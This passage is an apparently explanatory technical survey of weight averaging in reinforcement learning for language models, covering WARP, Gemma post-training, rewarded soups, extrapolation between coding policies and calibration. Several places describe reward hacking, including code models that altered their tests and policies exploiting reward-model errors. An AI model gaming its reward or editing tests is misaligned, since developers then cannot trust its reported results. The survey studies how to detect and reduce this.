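A check like this works only when a program can recognise a good answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, advises developers to make tasks checkable whenever they can, but says that open-ended helpfulness mostly isn't checkable. Learned reward models are still useful for that kind of task, and so is averaging them, as with Google's Gemma models, covered in the next section.

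Policies can also exploit checks. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that incorrect programs can pass weak tests, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites code models that altered the tests. Averaging reward models does not help in these cases because the fault is in the tests. The developer has to write better tests and keep the policy from editing them.

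## Averaged policies in reinforcement learning: WARP and the Gemma models

An averaged reward model delays reward hacking, but the policy can still drift far from its starting model. In June 2024 a Google DeepMind team, including most of the researchers behind WARM, applied averaging to the policy itself. *WARP* ("weight averaged rewarded policies"; Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) averages weights at three points in reinforcement learning, then repeats the procedure. The team wanted policies that earn more reward for the same amount of drift.

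### Reward against KL divergence

With the KL penalty from the previous section, reinforcement learning maximises

mean reward − γ × KL(policy, SFT model)

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, a good one with a reward of 1 and a bad one with a reward of 0, and the SFT model writes each of them half the time. A policy that writes the good one with probability p has a mean reward of p and a KL divergence of

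p × log(2p) + (1 − p) × log(2(1 − p))

Raising p from 0.5 to 0.75 adds 0.13 to the KL. Raising it from 0.75 to 0.9 adds another 0.24, so the KL grows faster as the reward rises. The best p satisfies log(p / (1 − p)) = 1/γ, which gives 0.73 for γ = 1 and 0.88 for γ = 0.5.

A high KL does no harm in this example because the reward is correct. In practice, it is a proxy for three problems that tend to come with a large shift in behaviour: the policy forgets abilities from pre-training, exploits errors in the reward model, and writes less varied responses.

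A run's final reward is therefore a poor measure of a training method, because a weaker penalty or a longer run would often raise it. Ramé and colleagues instead plot reward against KL and compare policies at equal KL. The policies that no other policy beats on both measures form the Pareto front, and a better method moves this front towards higher reward and lower KL.

### A moving reference for the KL penalty

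Most developers measure KL from the frozen SFT model throughout training. WARP instead uses an exponential moving average of the policy's own weights as the reference for the penalty. The reference starts out equal to the SFT model, and after every step the program moves it a fraction μ of the way towards the current policy. (This μ is 1 − β in the EMA formula from the first section.) With μ = 0.01, the influence of any past set of weights shrinks by 1% per step, so it halves every

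log 0.5 / log 0.99 ≈ 69 steps

The SFT weights' share of the reference shrinks at the same rate, to about 0.1% after 690 steps. If the policy moved steadily in one direction, the reference would follow about 99 steps behind. The penalty then limits how fast the policy changes more than how far it can go. The moving reference requires no extra memory, because training against a frozen SFT model also keeps a second set of weights.

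The team tested this on Gemma 7B, an open Google model, with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that raises or lowers the probability of each sampled response according to its reward. With the SFT model as the reference, the reward levelled off at about −0.62 for γ = 0.1 and about −0.46 for γ = 0.01. (Rewards can be negative because only the differences between them matter.) With no penalty, the reward rose very quickly, but largely through hacking. The team stopped that run after about 1,000 steps because its KL had reached 200. Training with the moving reference and γ = 0.1 earned about the same reward as training with the frozen reference and γ = 0.01 while KL was low, and then reached higher rewards.

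The paper gives μ = 0.01 as the default but 0.1 for this comparison. At 0.1 the half-life would be under seven steps, a much looser constraint, so the difference matters for reproducing the result. One of the two figures may be a misprint.

### Spherical interpolation

WARP next merges policies from separate runs that start from the same weights, each with its own moving reference. The runs differ only in prompt order, yet their task vectors end up almost perpendicular. Jang and colleagues found angles of 40 to 80 degrees between models tuned on labelled examples. Ramé and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning spreads the runs further apart because each policy learns from its own responses, whereas supervised models all imitate the same answers.

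Averaging perpendicular vectors shortens them. If two task vectors d₁ and d₂ both have length 1 and the angle between them is Ω, their plain average has length

√((1 + cos Ω) / 2)

At 90 degrees, cos Ω is zero and the length is √0.5, or about 0.71. The merged policy is closer to the starting point than either of the two policies it averages, which lowers its KL but limits how much reward it can gain.

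Spherical interpolation, or SLERP, follows the arc between the two vectors instead of the straight line:

A = w₀ + [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω]·d₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω]·d₂

Here w₀ is the shared start, and λ runs from 0 at one policy to 1 at the other. Halfway along a 90-degree arc, both fractions are sin 45° / sin 90°, or about 0.71. If each policy's task vector has length 1, the merged vector has length √(0.71² + 0.71²), or about 1, so merging no longer shortens it. Each policy's changes keep 71% of their size, compared with 50% in a plain average. This reduces the dilution that Cohere faced when it merged specialists.

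For two vectors of equal length, the halfway point on the arc is the plain average lengthened, by a factor of 1.41 at 90 degrees. Ramé and colleagues tried lengthening the average, which closed part of the gap but still fell behind SLERP at high rewards. This may be because SLERP treats each of Gemma's 28 layers separately, so the amount of lengthening depends on each layer's angle.

SLERP on complete weights behaves much like a plain average, as the team confirmed. Fine-tuning changes the weights so little that the weight vectors of two tuned models, measured from zero rather than from their shared start, point in almost the same direction. Over such a small angle, the arc that SLERP follows nearly coincides with the straight line used in plain averaging.

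The formula takes only two policies, so the team merged larger groups by adding one policy at a time, with λ = 1/M for the Mth. Merging three perpendicular task vectors this way scales the first two to 61% of their original size and the third to 50%, so the result depends on the order. Ramé and colleagues concede that this is probably not the best method, but scores varied little across five repetitions.

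A half-way SLERP merge of two policies earned a higher reward than either policy alone, at a slightly higher KL, while the plain average mainly reduced KL. Merging up to five policies brought further gains. The team also considered the Model Stock formula for WARP, which would return perpendicular models almost to their starting point, but it failed. SLERP's success suggests that much of what each run learned separately was useful, at least as the reward model scored it.

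### Back towards the start, then round again

The last merge moves the combined policy part of the way back to its starting weights, as in WiSE-FT. The team usually set α, the fraction of the change to keep, to 0.3.

Moving back is worthwhile if KL falls faster than reward. In the two-response example, suppose training has raised the probability of the good response from 0.5 to 0.9. Mixing the two models' predictions equally gives 0.7. That keeps half of the gain in reward but only 22% of the KL, which falls from 0.37 to 0.08. Ramé and colleagues prove a general version: if mixing weights has about the same effect as mixing predictions, the KL at α is at most α times the KL of the full merge. They have no proof that the mix keeps at least a proportional share of the gain in reward, but they assume it does because that is what they observed.

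In the Gemma experiments, KL was nearly proportional to α. Most of the benefit therefore came from the reward, which rose quickly as α increased from zero and then flattened.

The policy at α = 0.3 becomes the starting point for two more runs, and the procedure repeats. When the task vectors are perpendicular, 0.3 × 0.71, or about 21%, of each run's change carries over to the next starting point. After the last round, the developer can vary α between the original SFT model and the latest merge to get a range of policies without further training, and choose the one with the best balance.

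### Results on Gemma 7B

The main experiment had five rounds of two runs each. The runs lasted 9,000 steps in the first round, 7,000 in the second and third, and 5,000 in the last two. Mixing the merged policy with its starting weights gave a higher reward at equal KL than the runs that went into the merge. Longer runs helped even at low KL, since the developer could use a smaller α afterwards. The trade-off between reward and KL improved with every round, although the improvements became smaller.

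These rewards come from the same reward model that trained the policies. In the WARM experiments, a larger reward model provided an independent check, but here the team trained with the largest one available, so they had no better model to check it with. They also acknowledge that the reward model is reliable only at low KL. Some of the extra reward at high KL could therefore come from reward hacking that merging preserved or even strengthened.

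For this reason the team also compared the policies' responses with those of three open models from Mistral AI, on prompts held out from training. A policy's response scored 1.5 points if it was much better than the Mistral model's, 1 if better, 0.5 if slightly better and 0 for a tie. Worse responses received the corresponding negative scores. The table gives the mean scores.

| Gemma 7B version | Against Mistral 7B v1 | Against Mistral 7B v2 | Against Mixtral 8x7B |
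|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.0 release | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.08 |
| Gemma 1.1 release | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| One run with a moving reference | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| WARP, round 1 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| WARP, round 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 3 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| WARP, round 4 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| WARP, round 5 | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.17 |

A single run with the moving reference did about as well as the Gemma 1.1 release. Merging two runs and moving the merged weights back towards the initial weights added 0.05 to 0.07, and the next two rounds added 0.03 to 0.05. The last two rounds added nothing, even though the trade-off between reward and KL was still improving. This is a reason not to rely on the reward model alone.

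These margins are small on a scale where "slightly better" is worth 0.5, and the paper doesn't give their statistical uncertainty, though they are consistent across the three opponents. The table also doesn't include a comparison with a single policy trained for as many steps as the two runs in round 1 combined, so it doesn't separate the effect of merging from that of extra training.

The benchmark results look more impressive, but they support less:

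| Benchmark | Gemma 1.1 release (%) | WARP, round 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 55.6 | 66.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 25.6 | 31.0 |
| MBPP (short programs) | 39.0 | 45.4 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 46.9 | 50.0 |
| Big Bench Hard (varied reasoning) | 53.1 | 58.8 |
| MMLU (knowledge) | 56.4 | 57.6 |

Gemma 1.1 was a finished model with its own post-training, so the two models differ in more than WARP. The single run with the moving reference would have been a fairer comparison, but the team compared that run only on preferences. Still, the scores show that the model remained good at mathematics and coding after three rounds of reinforcement learning on conversation, which is consistent with WARP's aim of limiting forgetting.

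WARP uses far more compute than ordinary reinforcement learning. The three rounds behind the best policy took 46,000 training steps, about five times as many as one 9,000-step run, and all five rounds took 66,000. The runs within a round can proceed on separate machines without communicating. Ramé and colleagues call the extra compute "a feature rather than a bug", because it gives developers a way to keep improving a policy when a single run has stopped improving. However, the side-by-side results suggest that WARP itself stopped improving the policy after three rounds.

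### What the Gemma reports disclose

Google's technical reports on its later Gemma models show some of the ways this research was used, but none fully describes the averaging.

*Gemma 2* (2024), published about two months after the WARP paper, covers models with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights. Post-training consisted of SFT followed by reinforcement learning with a reward model about ten times larger than the policy. The developers then averaged "the models obtained after each phase". They may have averaged several SFT models with one another and several policies with one another, as Meta did at each stage of Llama 3, or they may have averaged the SFT model with the policy, which would resemble WARP's move back towards the start.

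A second, clearer sentence in the report describes a model soup, in which the developers averaged models from runs of the pipeline with different hyperparameters. They cite a 2024 paper by Ramé and colleagues for it, which could be either WARM or WARP. The account of post-training names neither method and doesn't mention averaged reward models, a moving reference or SLERP. The experiments in the report test distillation, attention layers and prompt formats, but not merging.

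*Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) is the only one of the three that names the methods. Its models have 1 to 27 billion weights. Their post-training combined distillation from a large tuned model with reinforcement learning "based on improved versions of" WARM, WARP and BOND. BOND trains a policy to imitate the best of several sampled responses. The rewards came from averaged reward models trained on human feedback, from running code, and from known answers to mathematics problems.

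This is good evidence that Google used both kinds of averaging in a released model. The account of post-training doesn't explain what the improvements were, how many policies or reward models went into each average, or how much either method contributed. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 scored 89.0% on MATH, compared with 55.6% for its predecessor, but the developers also changed the pre-training data, the distillation and the rewards. Checkable rewards for mathematics are at least as plausible a cause of the gain as averaging.

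*Gemma 4 Technical Report* (July 2026) describes post-training in a few lines. The approach was "similar" to Gemma 3's, except that the models can now write out their reasoning before they answer. The report doesn't mention merging, WARM or WARP, even in its references.

The word "similar" makes it likely that some averaging continued. Eight of WARP's ten authors are among the core contributors to Gemma 4, so the people who knew the method best were still there. Neither fact establishes that Google merged policies for these models. A team that relied more on checkable rewards could have dropped WARM without losing much, and it could have replaced WARP and still called the overall approach similar.

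### Policies trained on different rewards

WARP's policies all pursue the same reward. A year earlier, WARP's lead author had worked at Sorbonne Université on averaging policies that pursue different ones. Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, start from the fact that people disagree about what makes a good response. One reader wants a summary to be complete, while another cares more about its accuracy. A developer can combine two reward models into one reward,

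R = (1 − μ)·R₁ + μ·R₂

where μ is now the weight of the second reward, and train a policy on that. But this fixes the compromise before training, and every other compromise requires another run. With four rewards and steps of 0.1, there are 286 possible combinations.

To make a rewarded soup, the developer trains only one policy per reward, all from the same starting model, and takes a weighted average of their parameters. The developer can then change the compromise between rewards by adjusting each policy's share of the average, with no further training.

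The method extends linear mode connectivity to several rewards by assuming that, on each reward, the averaged policy scores at least as high as the weighted mean of the individual policies' scores. It also assumes that varying each policy's share of the average produces the whole Pareto front, so that no policy trained on a combined reward could beat the averaged policies on every reward at once.

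Both hold exactly in a model with one weight w and rewards R₁ = −(w − 1)² and R₂ = −(w + 1)². Training on R₁ gives w = 1, and training on R₂ gives w = −1. Their average, w = 0, scores −1 on each reward, while the two policies have a mean score of −2 on each. Training on an equal mix of the rewards also gives w = 0.

But the best shares may differ from the developer's desired mix of rewards. If R₂ were −4(w + 1)², the best policy for an equal mix would be w = −0.6, which requires giving the second policy a share of 0.8. It is therefore safer to choose the shares by testing several soups than to copy them from the desired mix. The purpose of this merge is to compromise between rewards, whereas a similar conflict counted as interference in Cohere's merge because the developers wanted one model to be good at everything.

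The researchers tested the idea on LLaMA-7B, an early Meta model, using tasks that included summarising news and Reddit posts, answering technical questions and acting as an assistant. For news summaries, one reward model scored completeness and the other accuracy. The soups' results lay above the straight line between those of the two policies, as the first assumption requires, and formed a front similar to the one produced by many separate training runs on combined rewards.

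The fronts can be compared by the area between each front and an ideal point, where a smaller area is better. The soups did slightly better than the separate runs on Reddit posts (1.176 compared with 1.186) and worse on news (0.367 compared with 0.340), so two runs came close to matching a larger set. An equal average of four assistant policies, each trained on its own reward model, also balanced all four rewards reasonably well.

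### Extrapolating between coding policies

A soup can only produce compromises between the policies that go into it. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (Zheng, Chambon and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens beyond such compromises, using policies trained to solve programming problems with rewards that differed in strictness. The strictest reward required a program to pass every test. Looser ones ignored tests with inputs above a certain length, so a slow, brute-force program could earn the reward. This is a controlled form of reward hacking, because the developer wants efficient programs but the looser rewards don't require them.

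The researchers trained a separate policy on each of six rewards, all from the same SFT model, and tested all six on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems, with the full set of tests. On hard problems, policies trained on strict rewards solved nearly the same number as those trained on loose rewards, but they more often failed by giving wrong answers, while the loose-reward policies more often ran out of time or memory. Some of the slow programs also contained hidden bugs, but the pattern remained after the researchers reclassified those programs.

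They then combined a loose and a strict policy:

A = (1 − α)·w(loose) + α·w(strict)

Values of α between 0 and 1 gave the same trade-off as training on intermediate rewards, much as in rewarded soups. Above 1, the result is no longer an average because the loose policy's share is negative. At α = 1.5, it is 1.5 times the strict weights minus 0.5 times the loose weights. Extrapolating this way continued the same trend, with fewer slow programs and more wrong answers than any trained policy produced. The share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Outside that range it fell, mostly because the model reached its token limit before finishing an answer in the required format.

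The pattern appeared in models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and in policies that reasoned without tools, ran Python, or used a full terminal. The smaller model tolerated less extrapolation.

Zheng and colleagues suggest using this to suppress reward hacking by training one policy on a reward that encourages the bad behaviour, then moving the strict policy's weights in the opposite direction. On the 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved, programs from the model at α = 2 ran on average 1.14 times as fast as the strict policy's (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27). On problems where the strict policy's programs took more than a second, the α = 2 model's programs ran 1.30 times as fast.

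These speeds exclude every problem that the extrapolated model no longer solved, and α = 2 lies beyond the range in which the solve rate held steady. Here the method therefore produces fewer slow programs but more wrong ones, and a developer would have to decide which is worse. The developer must also know which behaviour to suppress and be able to train a policy that shows more of it, which is easy for slow code but harder for hacking that nobody has noticed yet.

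The solve rate stayed nearly constant as α varied, but the set of solved problems changed considerably. Across the values of α that the researchers tried, the models always solved 24.4% of the hard problems and never solved 28.5%, while the remaining 47.2% depended on α. Sampling from five of these models instead of one raised the chance of at least one correct program in 250 attempts by 3.3%. The researchers chose the five models using the same problems on which they measured this gain. On newer problems, the choice helped only with large numbers of samples and submissions. The five models form a kind of ensemble, but producing their weights required only two training runs.

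### Merging policies with models from other stages

Developers can also merge a policy with models from other stages of training. *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) describes a model with 8 billion weights for controlling robots. Its developers merged checkpoints from SFT, general reinforcement learning and training in interactive environments. They used TIES, which had failed badly in Maiti and colleagues' tests on models from different teams. TIES keeps the larger weight changes whose signs agree across the task vectors, and the developers argue that this agreement is meaningful when the checkpoints come from one line of training. They then blended in a small share of an SFT model from a different line, choosing the shares to balance performance across general and robot tasks rather than to get the best score on any one.

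*XBot-Omni* (2026) describes another model for robots. Its developers also trained several specialist policies from one SFT model, a setting that suits averaging. Instead of averaging the specialists, they froze them and used them as teachers for a single student through on-policy distillation, as DeepSeek did for V4.

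## What averaging does to calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70 of every 100 answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Wortsman and colleagues (2022) found that their soups of image classifiers were more accurate but no better calibrated, which they listed as a limitation. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) found that averaging a tuned language model with its own base model made it much better calibrated. The two results are compatible because the soups contained only tuned models, while Hu and colleagues' averages included the untuned base model.

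### Expected calibration error

Both studies used expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, a researcher sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, then compares accuracy with mean confidence in each bin:

ECE = sum over all bins of (n / N) × |accuracy in the bin − mean confidence in the bin|

where n is the number of answers in the bin and N is the total number of answers. A perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of zero.

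Suppose a model's answers to 100 questions fall into two confidence bins. In the first, 60 answers have a mean confidence of 0.95 and 42 are right, an accuracy of 0.70. In the second, 40 answers have a mean confidence of 0.55 and 22 are right, an accuracy of 0.55. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.25 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.15. If a model isn't underconfident in any bin, as here, its ECE equals its overall mean confidence minus its overall accuracy (0.79 − 0.64).

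A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help a user decide which answers to trust. For example, a model that is right 40% of the time and reports 40% confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero. A second measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 when confidence is unrelated to correctness and 1 when every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

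### Soups of tuned models

Training settings can affect calibration by themselves, so Wortsman and colleagues tested averaging on 20 small CLIP models that differed only in their random seeds. They compared the uniform soup with an ensemble of the same models, measuring expected calibration error (ECE) with bins that each held the same number of answers. The soup and the ensemble were both more accurate than the single models, but only the ensemble had a lower ECE.

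An ensemble becomes less confident when its models disagree, because their scores partly cancel, and disagreement is a sign that the answer may be wrong. A soup would give the same scores as the ensemble if the network were linear in its weights, so the difference in calibration must come from the nonlinearity, though the paper doesn't explain how.

This was one test on one kind of image classifier, so it is weak evidence about language models. There is still reason to expect a similar result, because averaging doesn't remove errors that all the runs share. If post-training makes every run overconfident, a soup of those runs should be overconfident too. The base model wouldn't have this source of overconfidence because it hasn't been through post-training.

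### How tuning raises confidence

Hu and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of eight public models with 1 billion to 27 billion weights, from the Gemma 3, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. They use "instruction-tuned" to describe a model that has gone through all of its post-training, including reinforcement learning.

They measured calibration on multiple-choice questions. They don't give a formula for confidence, but it is presumably the probability of the model's top option divided by the total probability of all the options. For example, if the model gives the four options probabilities of 0.30, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, it chooses the first with a confidence of 0.30 / 0.40, or 75%. This may differ from the confidence the model would state in words.

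On MMLU-Pro, a knowledge and reasoning test with up to ten options per question, tuning raised the ECE of Gemma 3 12B from 0.02 to 0.53, while its accuracy fell from 42.4% to 39.8%. If the tuned model was overconfident at every confidence level, its mean confidence was about 93%. On GPQA, the graduate-level science test, the mean confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90%, while the accuracy of the 12B model changed by only one percentage point.

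ECE on MMLU-Pro rose in all eight models, reaching between 0.33 and 0.66 in the Gemma and Qwen families. It rose much less in Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.06 to 0.19, and that model also gained five points of accuracy. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports a smaller average effect in six models, with instruction tuning raising ECE by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Adding a chat template, the standard markers around each message in a conversation, raised it by almost three more. Tuning therefore seems to harm calibration quite generally, but the amount depends on the model and the test.

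### Mixing the base model back in

To reverse this, Hu and colleagues mixed each tuned model with its base model, as in WiSE-FT, where α is again the tuned model's share. For most pairs of models, they made nine mixtures, changing α in steps of 0.1, without further training. They mainly used spherical interpolation of the complete weights, which gave nearly the same results as a plain average on the multiple-choice tests.

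The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B. IFEval tests whether a response follows instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length. The mathematics problems are from the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. ToxiGen is a safety test on which higher scores are better.

| Tuned model's share (α) | MMLU-Pro accuracy (%) | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval (%) | Hard mathematics (%) | ToxiGen (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
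| 0 (base model) | 42.4 | 0.024 | 19.4 | 16.3 | 43.2 |
| 0.3 | 44.1 | 0.173 | 35.5 | 32.4 | 43.2 |
| 0.5 | 44.1 | 0.265 | 47.5 | 43.0 | 43.3 |
| 0.7 | 43.2 | 0.352 | 55.5 | 48.5 | 54.6 |
| 0.9 | 41.4 | 0.430 | 76.2 | 55.1 | 58.2 |
| 1 (tuned model) | 39.8 | 0.533 | 77.1 | 55.8 | 86.4 |

The half-way mixture was more accurate than either original on MMLU-Pro and had half the tuned model's ECE. Most of the improvement in ECE came from lower confidence. If the mixture was also overconfident throughout, its mean confidence was about 71%, compared with the tuned model's 93%, while its accuracy was only four points higher. Mixing restored only part of the lost calibration, since the mixture's ECE was still 11 times the base model's.

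Hu and colleagues suggest that tuning moves the weights into a narrow valley of the loss and that mixing moves them back towards a broader one. They didn't measure the width of either valley, and they acknowledge having no formal theory of why some mixtures beat both originals.

A simpler explanation, similar to the one for WiSE-FT, is that the mixture behaves roughly like an ensemble of the two models. For example, on a question with two options, suppose the base model's scores favour the right one by 1 point (73% confidence) and the tuned model's favour the wrong one by 3 points (95%). The averaged scores still favour the wrong option, but by only 1 point, so confidence in it falls to 73%. If the base model had favoured the right option by more than 3 points, the mixture would have chosen it. Mixing could therefore both reduce overconfidence and correct some answers.

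### The best share for each model

Hu and colleagues conclude that mixing works better in larger models and that the best α settles at around 0.4 to 0.5. Their detailed results support this for Gemma but not for Qwen. In the table, the plain average has the highest MMLU-Pro accuracy for five of the models.

| Model | Best α | Accuracy at best α (%) | Accuracy of the better original (%) | ECE at best α | ECE of the tuned model |
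|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.4 | 30.7 | 29.8 | 0.212 | 0.642 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.4 | 44.2 | 42.4 | 0.221 | 0.533 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.5 | 51.6 | 49.4 | 0.222 | 0.478 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.9 | 37.7 | 32.8 | 0.260 | 0.469 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.7 | 45.8 | 43.6 | 0.192 | 0.451 |

The largest gain was in the 3B Qwen model rather than the 7B one. The paper's headline gain of more than four points for the larger Gemma models is relative to the tuned model. The gain was about two points over the base model, which in both cases was the better of the two originals.

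MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so a two-point gain is unlikely to be luck, even for the best of nine mixtures. GPQA is less reliable because its percentages imply 1,192 scored answers, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.4 points. The best α on GPQA was 0.2 for Gemma 3 12B and 0.7 for the 27B model, but most of the mixtures scored too close together to rank with confidence.

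Extrapolating beyond the tuned model worsened accuracy, calibration and instruction following. When the researchers applied twice the tuning change to Gemma 3 12B, MMLU-Pro accuracy fell to 11.6%, ECE rose to 0.67, and the IFEval score was 10%. Extrapolation worked better in Zheng and colleagues' coding experiments, but the two policies they extrapolated between had already been through reinforcement learning.

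### Costs to instruction-following and safety

The mixtures that did best on MMLU-Pro would often make poor assistants. At α = 0.5, Gemma 3 12B lost about half of its IFEval gain from tuning. A smaller share of the base model is more practical. The 27B model at α = 0.8 scored 75.6% on IFEval, compared with 80.6% for the tuned model, and lost only a point in mathematics. Its MMLU-Pro accuracy rose from 47.8% to 50.6%, and its ECE fell from 0.48 to 0.31.

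Other model families lost more of their instruction-following ability with a smaller share of the base model mixed in. At α = 0.9, the IFEval score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 73.0% to 39.2%, and that of Qwen2.5 7B fell from 71.4% to 56.8%. A developer therefore can't copy a value of α from one family to another without checking its effect on instruction-following.

Some of these abrupt changes may come from a difference in prompt format rather than from the weights, for example if the released model used a chat template and some of the mixtures didn't. The ECE of the Llama mixtures on MMLU-Pro stayed between 0.048 and 0.064 from α = 0.1 to 0.9, then tripled to 0.191 in the released tuned model. For Qwen2.5 7B at α = 0.6, a plain average and a spherical one scored within 0.3 points of each other on all three multiple-choice tests, yet their IFEval scores were 32.7% and 53.4%. If the prompts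 did differ, part of the apparent recovery in calibration came from the prompt. This can't explain the whole result for Gemma 3 12B, whose ECE also fell steadily from one mixture to the next.

Scores on the ToxiGen safety test changed just as abruptly. Replacing a tenth of the tuned weights with base weights lowered the score from 86.4% to 58.2% for Gemma 3 12B and from 82.8% to 58.1% for Qwen2.5 7B. ToxiGen is a dataset for detecting hate speech, and the base Gemma model and its first five mixtures all scored 43.2% or 43.3%, which looks more like models giving the same answer to every item than a gradual change in behaviour. The test may therefore measure whether the models can recognise hateful statements more than whether they write them, although Hu and colleagues interpret the lower scores as a rise in toxicity. Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, stayed within about four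 points for each family.

Hu and colleagues argue that mixing adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model and no mixture is less safe than that model. But the Qwen mixtures scored up to 2.5 points below their base model on ToxiGen, a small difference. The argument also covers only misuse by people who could run the base model themselves. A company that serves a mixture to customers needs it to be as safe as the tuned model it replaces, and Hu and colleagues call for thorough safety testing before anyone deploys one.

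### Temperature scaling

A developer can also lower a model's confidence without changing its weights. Temperature scaling divides all of the model's scores by a number T before converting them to probabilities:

probability of option i = exp(sᵢ / T) / sum over all options j of exp(sⱼ / T)

where s is an option's score. If one option leads the other by 3 points, its probability is 95% at T = 1 and 82% at T = 2. The order of the options never changes, so the model chooses the same answer and its accuracy stays the same. To find T, the developer takes some questions with known answers and picks the value that gives the lowest loss on them.

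Hu and colleagues give three reasons to prefer mixing: temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, requires labelled questions for each task, and doesn't improve open-ended writing. The first is true by construction. The second is weaker because finding the best α for mixing also requires labelled questions, although a developer can use 0.5 by default.

They didn't measure the ECE of a tuned model after temperature scaling, so their results don't show which method calibrates better. A well-chosen temperature might reduce Gemma 3 12B's ECE below the half-way mixture's 0.265. If the developer used that temperature only to report confidence, the model would also keep its full ability to follow instructions. Mixing has a clearer advantage when the developer wants different answers as well as lower confidence.

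### Training a model to judge its own answers

Other methods are meant to protect calibration during training. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) reports that label smoothing reduced calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Ordinary SFT pushes the probability of the correct next token towards 100%, while label smoothing sets a slightly lower target and spreads the remaining probability over the other tokens.

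*EPICAR* (Yeom, Sok and colleagues, 2026) compared another kind of training directly with mixing. The training method, EpiCaR, builds on STaR, in which a model writes solutions to problems and then trains on the ones that reach the right answer. Because STaR discards wrong solutions, the model gets no practice at recognising them. EpiCaR keeps them for a second task, in which the model reads a solution and answers "yes" or "no" to whether it is correct. The researchers ran three rounds of each method on MATH problems.

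They measured confidence with the same question:

confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This differs from the confidence in Hu and colleagues' tests, so the ECE values aren't comparable between the two studies. The mixing baseline averaged the original model with the STaR model, and the researchers reported the share that gave the best balance of accuracy and calibration. These are the results for the four larger models, with accuracy first and ECE in brackets:

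| Model | Original | STaR | STaR mixed with the original | EpiCaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 7.6% (0.376) | 7.4% (0.382) | 7.6% (0.377) | 8.6% (0.108) |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.3% (0.496) | 13.5% (0.494) | 13.7% (0.492) | 14.4% (0.415) |
| Qwen3 4B | 40.7% (0.093) | 43.2% (0.273) | 42.6% (0.240) | 43.5% (0.137) |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.9% (0.196) | 49.5% (0.179) | 48.1% (0.190) | 49.8% (0.131) |

EpiCaR had the highest accuracy on all four models and a lower ECE than mixing on each. However, only Qwen3 4B is a fair test of whether mixing can restore calibration, because it is the only one whose calibration STaR made much worse. STaR slightly improved the calibration of Qwen3 8B, and the two Llama models were badly calibrated to begin with, so mixing with the original model had no good calibration to recover.

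In Qwen3 4B, mixing worked much as it had for Hu and colleagues. As the STaR model's share fell from 1 to 0.4, ECE fell from 0.273 to 0.143, almost as low as EpiCaR's. Accuracy also fell, from 43.2% to 41.6%, so EpiCaR was still better overall.

EpiCaR's advantage didn't extend to the smallest models. It raised ECE from 0.101 to 0.297 in Qwen3 1.7B and from 0.841 to 0.871 in Llama 3 1B. Results were also uneven on GSM8K, a school mathematics test not used in training, where ECE fell from 0.303 to 0.020 for Llama 3 3B but rose from 0.215 to 0.364 for Qwen3 8B. AUROC on GSM8K improved for both, so confidence became better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, even in Qwen3 8B, where calibration worsened.

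Temperature scaling can correct that kind of error. It lowered the ECE of the EpiCaR version of Qwen3 1.7B from 0.297 to 0.079, and mixing that version with the original model before scaling brought ECE down to 0.018. But when a question has only two answers, temperature scaling can't bring a confidence from above 50% to below it, because the more probable answer stays more probable at any temperature. If a model is right 13.3% of the time and gives "yes" a probability above 50% on every solution, its ECE can't fall below about 0.37. The original Llama 3 8B, which had that accuracy, had an ECE of 0.384 after scaling.

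EpiCaR also requires more work than mixing, which needs only the two sets of weights. The developer needs problems whose answers a program can check, and has to generate solutions and train on them for several rounds.

### Variety in sampled answers

A model that gives nearly all the probability to one answer also tends to repeat that answer when sampled several times. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) found that instruction tuning lowered models' entropy, a measure of how widely they spread their probabilities, and raised their loss on text.

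Hu and colleagues tested whether mixing restores variety. On NoveltyBench, which counts distinct ideas in responses to open-ended prompts and rates their usefulness, the tuned Gemma 3 12B produced little variety and the base model produced unfocused responses. Some mixtures balanced variety and usefulness better. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers that groups of people give to a question, the best mixture scored 20.4, compared with 18.2 for the tuned model and 7.7 for the base model.

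Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, studied variety in mathematical solutions. They measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled solutions is right. If a model solves a given problem with probability ρ on each attempt,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − ρ)ᵏ

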